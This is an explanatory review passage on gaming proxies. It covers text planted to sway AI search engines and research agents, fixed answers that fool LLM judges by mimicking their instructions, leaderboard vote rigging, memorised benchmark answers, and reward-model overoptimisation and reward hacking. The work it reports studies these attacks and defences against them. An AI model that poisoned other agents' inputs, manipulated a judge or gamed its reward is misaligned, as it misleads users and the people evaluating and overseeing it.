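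The choice of rewriting model mattered too. When three models rewrote the same pages, GPT-5-mini's versions did best at the writing step 73% of the time. GPT-5-mini also wrote the answers, so this could be another case of a model favouring text like its own, as in the ranking contests. But its versions also did best 63% of the time at reranking, which used a model from a different company.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested older kinds of spam on AI search engines. According to *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), they found that retrieval filtered out 98.2% of it before it reached the language model, while text aimed at the model still got through. Answer engines therefore seem to benefit from the defences built up over years against keyword stuffing and link farms, but fluent text written to influence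 a model has few of the features those defences detect.

### Which methods move a ranking

Published results on GEO are hard to compare because each team uses its own test. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, put 15 methods through the same one. A language model ranked lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, after reading their descriptions. The researchers changed one description at a time, for 729 items in all, and measured the gain as

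(old place − new place)/(number of items − 1)

Moving from last place to first is a gain of 1.

| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Strings of text computed from the ranking model's internal weights | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| One request to a language model for a persuasive addition | 0.05 |
| Rewriting the description in a set style (six strongest styles) | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Repeated attempts, keeping the additions that rank best | 0.18 |

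In a list of ten, a gain of 0.18 is about 1.6 places. Repeated attempts also moved 24% of items into first place.

The same small model wrote the additions for both the single request and the repeated attempts, so the gain more than tripled because the exploiter tested additions on the ranker. This testing took an average of only 74 rankings per item. Knowing the ranker's internal weights helped much less, perhaps because the exploiter did not know the exact instructions the ranker would receive.

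The main ranker was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. No method gained more than 0.10 on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest of the four language models to influence. One method's texts gained an average of 0.25 under its inventors' own test but 0.05 under the shared one, so large gains reported in a single paper deserve caution.

### Planted text in research agents

*Research agents* run many searches for one question and then write a long report. The searches vary from run to run, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, show that they often lead to the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to some of them. An attacker can therefore plant text where an agent may read it.

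A team from Cornell Tech gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public writes the content, most often Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

To avoid posting false text online, Zhang and colleagues simulated the manipulation by intercepting search results before they reached the agent. Whenever the results included the community page that came up most often for a topic, their program added about 13 words promoting something that did not exist, about half the length of a result's usual extract.

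| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented item, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The paper's abstract gives the range of 38% to 51% as if it applied to all reports, which overstates the effect.

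The planted text still had an effect when it was surrounded by much more genuine text. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads from up to three altered pages per topic, and the planted text made up at most 4% of everything retrieved. Among the runs that retrieved an altered page, 30% to 53% produced a report naming the invented item. OmniThink was the most resistant in both tests, probably because it passes on only the three chunks of text most similar to each section of its report.

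The results also varied by subject. In runs where the agents retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30%.

After the press covered a draft of the study, moderators of a Reddit community about supplements said people were already planting text in the community, and changed how they moderated it. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, and 46 of the resulting reports named a compound the researchers had made up.

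The simulation leaves out moderators, who might delete a planted comment before an agent finds it. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini to write, and a more capable model might rely less on planted comments. Testing commercial agents would have meant putting false text on the live web, so the team counted those agents' citations instead. Community sites supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so commercial agents may differ greatly in their exposure to planted comments.

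Zhang and colleagues also examined three defences. Blocking eight community sites stopped this manipulation, because the agent never saw the altered pages. In Co-STORM, blocking reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2, while a grading model's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers nevertheless say in the abstract that blocking degrades quality. They argue that the score mainly reflects how well the language model writes, and so may not capture the loss of people's first-hand experience. Blocking these sites also does not prevent manipulation through other sites that the public can edit.

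Screening text before the agent reads it would lower quality whenever the filter removed an honest post, but the team did not measure how often that would happen. Having a language model check every text from a community site would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. A filter for unnatural wording used less computation but performed poorly, because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts and the filter tended to flag the honest ones.

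The third defence examined the finished report, and the team did not measure its effect on quality either. Manipulated reports resembled clean reports on the same question more than clean reports on different questions resembled one another. This is a weak test, because two reports on the same question would usually be alike. Still, one extra recommendation changes very little of a long report, and a real service would have no clean copy for comparison.

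### Filters and false alarms

A filter could catch every manipulated page by flagging everything, so its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. Nimase and colleagues used a language model as a judge, with its threshold set to flag 6% of the original product descriptions, and a list of promotional words and phrases that flagged the same share. When either filter flagged a changed description, they restored the original, which removed any gain from the change.

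| Method | Gain without a filter | Gain left by the judge | Gain left by both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, text by Llama | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Repeated attempts, text by Qwen | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

Combining the two filters helped because they caught different texts, but together they flagged 10% of the original descriptions. The judge was the same Qwen model that wrote the hardest additions to catch, which may partly explain why it missed them. Thresholds also transferred badly. One meant to flag 5% of honest descriptions flagged 43% in a collection the researchers had not used to set it.

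SCI-Defense, a filter by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to score each product listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. The filter moves a listing to the bottom if any device scores at least 0.8 or the weighted average reaches 0.55. Two simpler checks test for garbled text and exaggerated relevance.

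SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of texts that imitated a reasoned analysis and 96.2% of those that imitated customer reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. It reduced the share of manipulated items that reached the top three from 57% to 6.7%.

The filter did much worse on subtler changes. It caught only 2% to 3% of rewrites that added statistics, sounded more confident or repeated keywords, although those rewrites seldom moved an item far in these tests. It caught just half of the imitation analyses on web pages, where the arguments sounded less like sales pitches.

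As a partial test of how exploiters might adapt, Yu and colleagues shortened the manipulated texts to the length of honest ones. Depending on how they made the cuts, 17.5% to 19% of the shortened texts reached the top three, compared with 51% of the full versions. The filter hardly lowered these rates, which stayed between 15% and 19%. They left a full test, with exploiters who know how the filter works, to future work. They also used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the manipulated texts, rank the items and judge them, which may have made detection easier. The paper lists TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the filter, as an affiliation.

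Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, defend both the ranking of sources and the writing of the answer. They train a reranker to place a page's original version, and other relevant pages, above a version rewritten for generative engine optimisation (GEO). They also give the answer-writing model guidelines for choosing sources, which another model refined by comparing successful and failed defences.

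The training used 36 examples from three rewriting methods. In 616 tests covering those methods and four new ones, the average share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.32% to 6.20% across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Use of other pages did not fall, and a judging model found almost no change in the quality of the answers.

The 50.32% includes pages that the answers would have used anyway. In Kim and colleagues' engine, for instance, answers cited half of the pages in the sample before anyone rewrote them. The rewritten pages in Li and colleagues' tests kept the original facts, so the defence demotes accurate pages for their style. A plumber who used a similar tool to make her page clearer might see it demoted along with the exploiters' pages. The tests do not show how often that would happen.

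Li and colleagues report no tests against exploiters who adapt to their defence. The four methods were new to the reranker, but they were not designed to get past it. In *GEO-BENCH*, trying out additions on the ranker more than tripled the gain, and exploiters could try out text on a defended engine in the same way. Nimase and colleagues did not test their own judge against adaptive exploiters either, but they warn that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken detection defences in other fields.

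### Self-ranking lists and Google's rule

Companies can try to influence answers without these tools by publishing a list of the best products in their field and putting their own first. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested this with an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He posted it on his website with himself at the top, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it.

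Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so his page had little competition at retrieval. The test shows that an engine may repeat a claim that appears on only one site. It is weaker evidence about questions such as which laptop to buy, where a false list would compete with thousands of other pages. Some of this manipulation is organised on a larger scale, and *GEOHunter* (2026) maps one GEO network on the live web.

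On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam rules also cover AI-written answers in its search results. Its policy page now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that the change added no new rules but applied existing rules to these answers, such as those on hidden text and mass-produced pages. The policy does not cover other companies' answer engines.

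The policy is easiest to apply to tricks such as hidden text, which an honest site owner rarely needs. A list in which a company ranks its own product first is harder to judge, because the company may sincerely believe that its product is the best and may have compared it fairly with the others.

Lily Ray, the search consultant who predicted a massive Google update, tested 100 queries and found that AI Overviews' citations of self-ranking lists had fallen by 38%, Rijo reported. The lists' influence may have fallen by less, because an answer can repeat a list's claims without citing it. Citation counts also can't show whether Google caused the drop by enforcing its policy or by changing how it retrieves pages for all kinds of questions.

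## Gaming the tests that rank AI models

AI developers compete for rank too. On Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, anyone can ask two anonymous models a question. The visitor votes for the better answer and then learns which models wrote them. The site, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, turns the votes into a leaderboard. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that investors now judge billions of dollars of investment partly by its scores.

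The leaderboard uses *Bradley-Terry* scores, which are numbers chosen so that the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. If models A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

A model's test score is a proxy for how useful the model is. A developer can raise the score without building a more useful model by choosing which result to publish, training on the test or similar data, or exploiting the judge.

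### Publishing the best of many results

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Developers could see how each variant scored and did not have to publish the results. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

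Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some variants score too high by luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 random draws is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so luck adds about 20 points to the top score. It would add about 6 points with two variants and about 22 with 50, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting the number of variants tested at a time, for example to three, which would still leave about 8 points of luck.

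An error of 10 points is realistic. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ranges overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

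The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which variants could differ in quality, but they reported its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depended on a spread in quality that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the benefit of luck at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives the same answer if the error is 5 points instead of 10, as it would be with four times as many votes.

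LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* separates luck from real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in. If luck adds 11 points to a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, and the model collects another 3,000 after release, luck adds only about 5.5 points to the combined score.

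New votes do not help if the variant is really better at pleasing voters but no more useful. In April 2025, Willison quoted LMArena's statement that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

### What Arena changed

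Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, partly addresses both problems. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version the public will get, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or withhold the score.

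Developers may still test several private variants, withdraw any of them and keep the scores to themselves, although Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside over 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues also called private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies and saw no academic laboratory using it. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle, but a large company has more variants to submit.

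### Training on the test

Each private variant also brings its developer more questions from the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 *open-weight* models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena disputed an earlier version of these figures and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The later figures add up to a similar share, 38.6%.

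Past questions help a developer prepare for future ones. Of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To find out how much this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

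The study's often-quoted 112% gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on an automated test. It came from training on Arena data, although second-hand accounts sometimes attribute it to private testing and selective publication. LMArena objected that the experiment used no human votes, so it does not show how far a model would rise on the leaderboard.

It is hard to say how much of that gain came from gaming. The version trained on the most Arena data scored 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 66.5% for the version trained on none. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. However, training on real questions could make a model better at conversation without adding to its academic knowledge. LMArena, quoted in The Decoder, calls it "a positive thing" if data helps models suit the preferences of millions of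 people.

### Fooling an automatic judge

Human votes take weeks to collect, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these benchmarks with a program that gave the same useless answer to every question.

| Benchmark | Fixed answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
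| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Fixed answers that used self-praise to ask for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge confused it with the material it was supposed to assess. A handwritten version won 76.8% of comparisons. The researchers then improved it by trying many small changes and keeping those that worked best on a public set of questions. They never used the benchmark's own questions, so keeping those secret would not have stopped them.

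The handwritten version had a win rate of only 2.9% when the judge was a small Llama 3 model, perhaps because that model was worse at following instructions of any kind. After a search aimed at that judge, the fixed answer's win rate was 95.4%.

Zheng and colleagues tried two defences. One was to keep the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret. This failed in a test with the small Llama judge, where an answer developed on reworded instructions still had a 92.1% win rate under the real ones. The other, a filter for unnatural text, missed the handwritten version.

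Anyone who read the fixed answer would see at once that it was useless. But the trick also worked when the researchers attached it to ordinary answers, which might look less suspicious to a reader checking a few samples. The experiment does not show that any developer has cheated this way. The main judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, so newer judges may be harder to fool.

### Rigging the votes

Rankings based on human votes have a different weakness, because one manipulator can pose as many voters. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple program could usually recognise a chosen model with over 95% accuracy from the words in its answer. The manipulator asks a question, uses the program to check whether the chosen model wrote either answer, and votes for it if so.

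In a simulation using past Arena votes, the fifth-placed model needed 3,127 rigged votes to reach first place. Any one model appears in few of the pairs, so collecting those votes took about 206,000 questions. If Arena had no defences, the main expense would be building the recognition program, at about $440.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a manipulator can also promote a model by voting on pairs that don't include it. A vote against a close rival lowers the rival's score whichever model it is paired with, and the promoted model may then overtake it. In simulations, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

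*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) adds two methods that do not require fake votes on particular models. A developer's supporters can ask questions in a language that its model handles unusually well, then vote honestly. They can also enter extra models that the developer's model beats more easily than its rivals do.

Adding a model can change how the others rank. Suppose B beats A in 55% of votes, so B ranks first. Someone then enters C, which loses to A 90% of the time and to B 60% of the time. If every pair gets the same number of votes, A now wins an average of 67.5% and B only 57.5%, so A takes first place although neither A nor B has changed.

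Fleisig and colleagues tested these methods on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. Rigged votes raised a model by up to 20 places, extra models by up to 15, and all the methods together by up to 45. The largest effects required as many as 10,000 added votes, a tenth of the total. That many votes would usually have less effect on Arena, which has collected over three million, although a new model with few votes would be easier to move.

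Arena already had bot detection and limits on how often people could vote. It began adding logins and CAPTCHAs after the weakness described in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* was reported in August 2024. In January 2025, the site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings.

Refusing repeated questions would make manipulation far more expensive, because the manipulator would have to train a new recognition program for every question. At about $2.20 per program, 206,000 questions would cost over $450,000. The rule would also discard honest votes, since about a fifth of the questions Cohere received were repeats or near-repeats. And it might not stop a developer from promoting its own model, because the developer could train the model to leave a hidden mark in its answers.

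### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

A computer can grade programming tests by running the code, but the grading can still be wrong. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model passes if its fix satisfies tests that it cannot see. Some correct fixes failed those tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and published the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

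In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one hidden test required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

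The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks that OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If solving those 82 tasks required having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached.

Some models had seen answers to the benchmark's tasks, because the tasks come from public software projects and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their official repairs from memory. Given only a task's number, Gemini reproduced parts of the description and the exact repair. Memorised answers raise a model's score even if its developer did not intend it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found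 fewer and milder signs of memorised answers.

Scores on the public part of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after about five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researcher-supervised AI agents and a separate group of engineers then reviewed them.

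| Benchmark | Tasks | How OpenAI chose tasks to review | Faulty tasks found | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that an older model often failed | About 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 picked out by a filter | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are faulty. Some of the hidden tests accepted incomplete repairs, while others required things the instructions left out. On that estimate, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some faulty tasks, but the score alone cannot show whether it did so through good work, a lucky guess or memory.

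OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use. Still, it published examples that others can check, and its second audit contradicted the company's own advice.

### Do other kinds of test last longer?

Private questions prevent developers from training on the exact test. OpenAI now favours tests such as GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. This takes much more labour than reusing public code, and outsiders cannot easily look for faulty questions. Secrecy also does little to protect a weak judge, as Zheng and colleagues showed with their fixed answer.

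Constantly renewing the questions makes memorised answers less useful, but Arena renews its questions only partially, and some repeat. Developers can also learn what kinds of answers voters like, and those preferences change more slowly than the questions. Renewal also makes scores harder to compare over time. Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard whose questions shifted from one kind of task to another. When they removed one of four models halfway through, the final order changed because that model's old results no longer reflected how it would have done on the new questions.

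Tests that score outcomes give a model less chance to win by sounding good. But SWE-bench was such a test, and its problems came largely from checks that were too strict or too lenient. A capable model may also find a way to pass the checks without doing the task.

Better checks can bring back an older weakness. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a new way to score how reliably AI agents use a computer's command line. Arena replaced simple rules with a language model as judge because the rules had counted some correct commands as errors and missed some real errors. Unlike the rules, the model can consider a command's purpose, but developers now have a reason to learn what influences its scores.

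## How exploitation grows with the optimiser's power

A developer who tests 27 equally good variants on a leaderboard and publishes the highest score gains about 20 points by luck, and would gain more by testing more variants. An optimiser becomes more powerful when it tries more options, trains for longer or finds options that a weaker one would miss. Whether the designer benefits from the extra power depends largely on the kind of error in the proxy.

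### Choosing on a noisy score

Suppose that a proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An item that scores 4 points above average then has an expected goal value only 2 points above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. The expected gain in the goal is the gain in the score multiplied by

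Var(goal)/(Var(goal) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of the goal, only a quarter of a high score is real.

In this case, which is the mildest form of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a wider search still helps. Finding an item that scores 8 points above average instead of 4 raises the expected goal value from 2 to 4. The shortfall also doubles, so the designer is more disappointed by the winner but never worse off for having searched.

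The outcome is different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than the goal's, demanding ever higher scores eventually brings the expected goal value back to average.

For example, let the goal have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the error exceed any value t above 1 with probability 1/t². Items that score above 3 have an average goal value of about 0.84. The average falls to 0.21 for items above 10 and 0.02 for items above 100. A goal value of 10 is practically impossible, so almost every item that scores above 10 does so because of the error.

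Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the goal has no upper limit, and the error is independent of the goal and has a light enough tail, the expected goal value rises without limit as the required score rises. However, the two cases can be hard for a designer to tell apart because they can look alike among ordinary items. They differ in rare extremes, which a check of a few hundred typical items would probably miss.

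### The overoptimisation curve

Developers of language models often train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then use its scores to improve the language model. Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward and used smaller reward models, trained on its choices, as proxies.

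The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the divergence, they found that the true reward follows

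d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The α term dominates early on, so the true reward rises. The β term grows with the square of d and eventually makes the reward fall.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The reward then peaks where d is α/(2β), or 2.

| Answers to choose from | Divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
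| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

By 22,000 answers, a quarter of the gain has been lost, but the chosen answer's proxy score is still rising because each extra answer is another chance of a higher score.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, in which the language model itself changes to earn higher scores, a similar formula, d(α − β log d), fitted better. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly.

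Normally distributed errors like those in the first example cannot explain the fall, because with such errors the goal always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

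A designer can counter this by collecting fresh judgements and training a new proxy during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. The new proxies reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not from ordinary noise.

The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. But the researchers compared only two sizes for each proxy. They also thought their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that the formula might fail for models that were.

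### Limits on safe optimisation

Developers often penalise a model for diverging from its usual behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this penalty improved the true reward no more than stopping early would have. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose an error in the proxy gives one answer in a million a score of a million. A model that gave this answer one time in a thousand would gain about 1,000 points on average, with a divergence of only about 0.006. It would behave normally the rest of the time, so its performance on the true goal would hardly improve.

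Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Searching for strings of text with exceptionally high scores produced only modest gains. But their encouraging result requires the errors to be independent of the goal, and they doubt that this is true. A score that a program calculates, such as points in a buggy game, could also have a much heavier tail than a reward model's score.

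Later research has extended the 2022 curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that performance still rises and then falls as ordinary best-of-n selection chooses from more answers, but keeps improving with the pessimistic selection rule it proposes.

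Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address a question that Gao and colleagues left open, namely how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A designer with M comparisons between answers and a divergence budget of K can gain at most

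σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The budget limits the gain because little divergence means little selection. The data limit it because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the designer knows nothing about the rest.

The divergence budget should therefore grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. If 10,000 relevant comparisons are enough for one budget, a budget twice as large needs roughly 100 million. Allowing more divergence than the data support cannot raise the limit, and it risks the kind of decline shown in Gao and colleagues' curves.

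Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. The best true reward grew with √log M, as predicted, and this form explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons contained noise. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slowly diminishing gains from extra data than for the square root. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a language model on the proxy. The formula also does not cover a model that looks for ways to interfere with the scoring.

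### More capable agents and sudden shifts

A hand-written score can have a flaw that only a capable optimiser finds. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed scores for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed score and measured how well the agents achieved the intended goal. To vary the agents' power, they changed the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their information.

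More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

In one traffic task, the goal was to keep journeys short, but the score rewarded the average speed of all cars. Smaller agents let a car merge from a slip road, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger agents kept the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second, and letting one more car merge at 20 would slow them to 22. The average speed of all 21 cars is 21.9 if the car merges and 23.8 if it stays stopped, so the score is higher when that car never finishes its journey.

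Pan and colleagues found that such shifts come with little warning, so a designer cannot rely on extrapolating from weaker agents. The proxy and true rewards were also strongly correlated in most of the tasks. A designer who saw the two rewards agree in a weak agent would have learned little about a strong one.

More powerful agents did not always do harm, however. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they scored higher on both measures, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start. The researchers deliberately designed the nine proxy scores to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary proxy scores fail.

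### What happens to the things a score leaves out

The highway score left out the time people spent waiting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about such omissions. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so they can't maximise all of them at once. The designer gives an optimiser a score that covers only some of these attributes.

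If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the score through an attribute that is included, so it would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommendation site whose goal is to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. The squares of the four values cannot total more than 100. Suppose that no value can fall below zero and that the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for variety and well-being, a total of 18.8. If the optimiser's score counts only revenue and engagement, raising both to 5 at first improves the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. But the optimiser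 continues until revenue and engagement are each 7.1 and the other two are zero, which reduces the total to 14.1.

The first theorem alone does not guarantee a bad outcome, because the omitted attributes might matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*: for any level of value, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed, bounded set. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete score can push the total value below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

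Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness does not identify the cases in which proxies fail. In one example, happiness x and beauty y must satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Suppose a world has happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and its true value is x + y. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If the world starts with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not by itself guarantee that optimisation does harm. The second theorem requires that the omitted attributes can fall very low, but here beauty cannot fall below zero.

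Compactness is also too strong an assumption, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower bound. Proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

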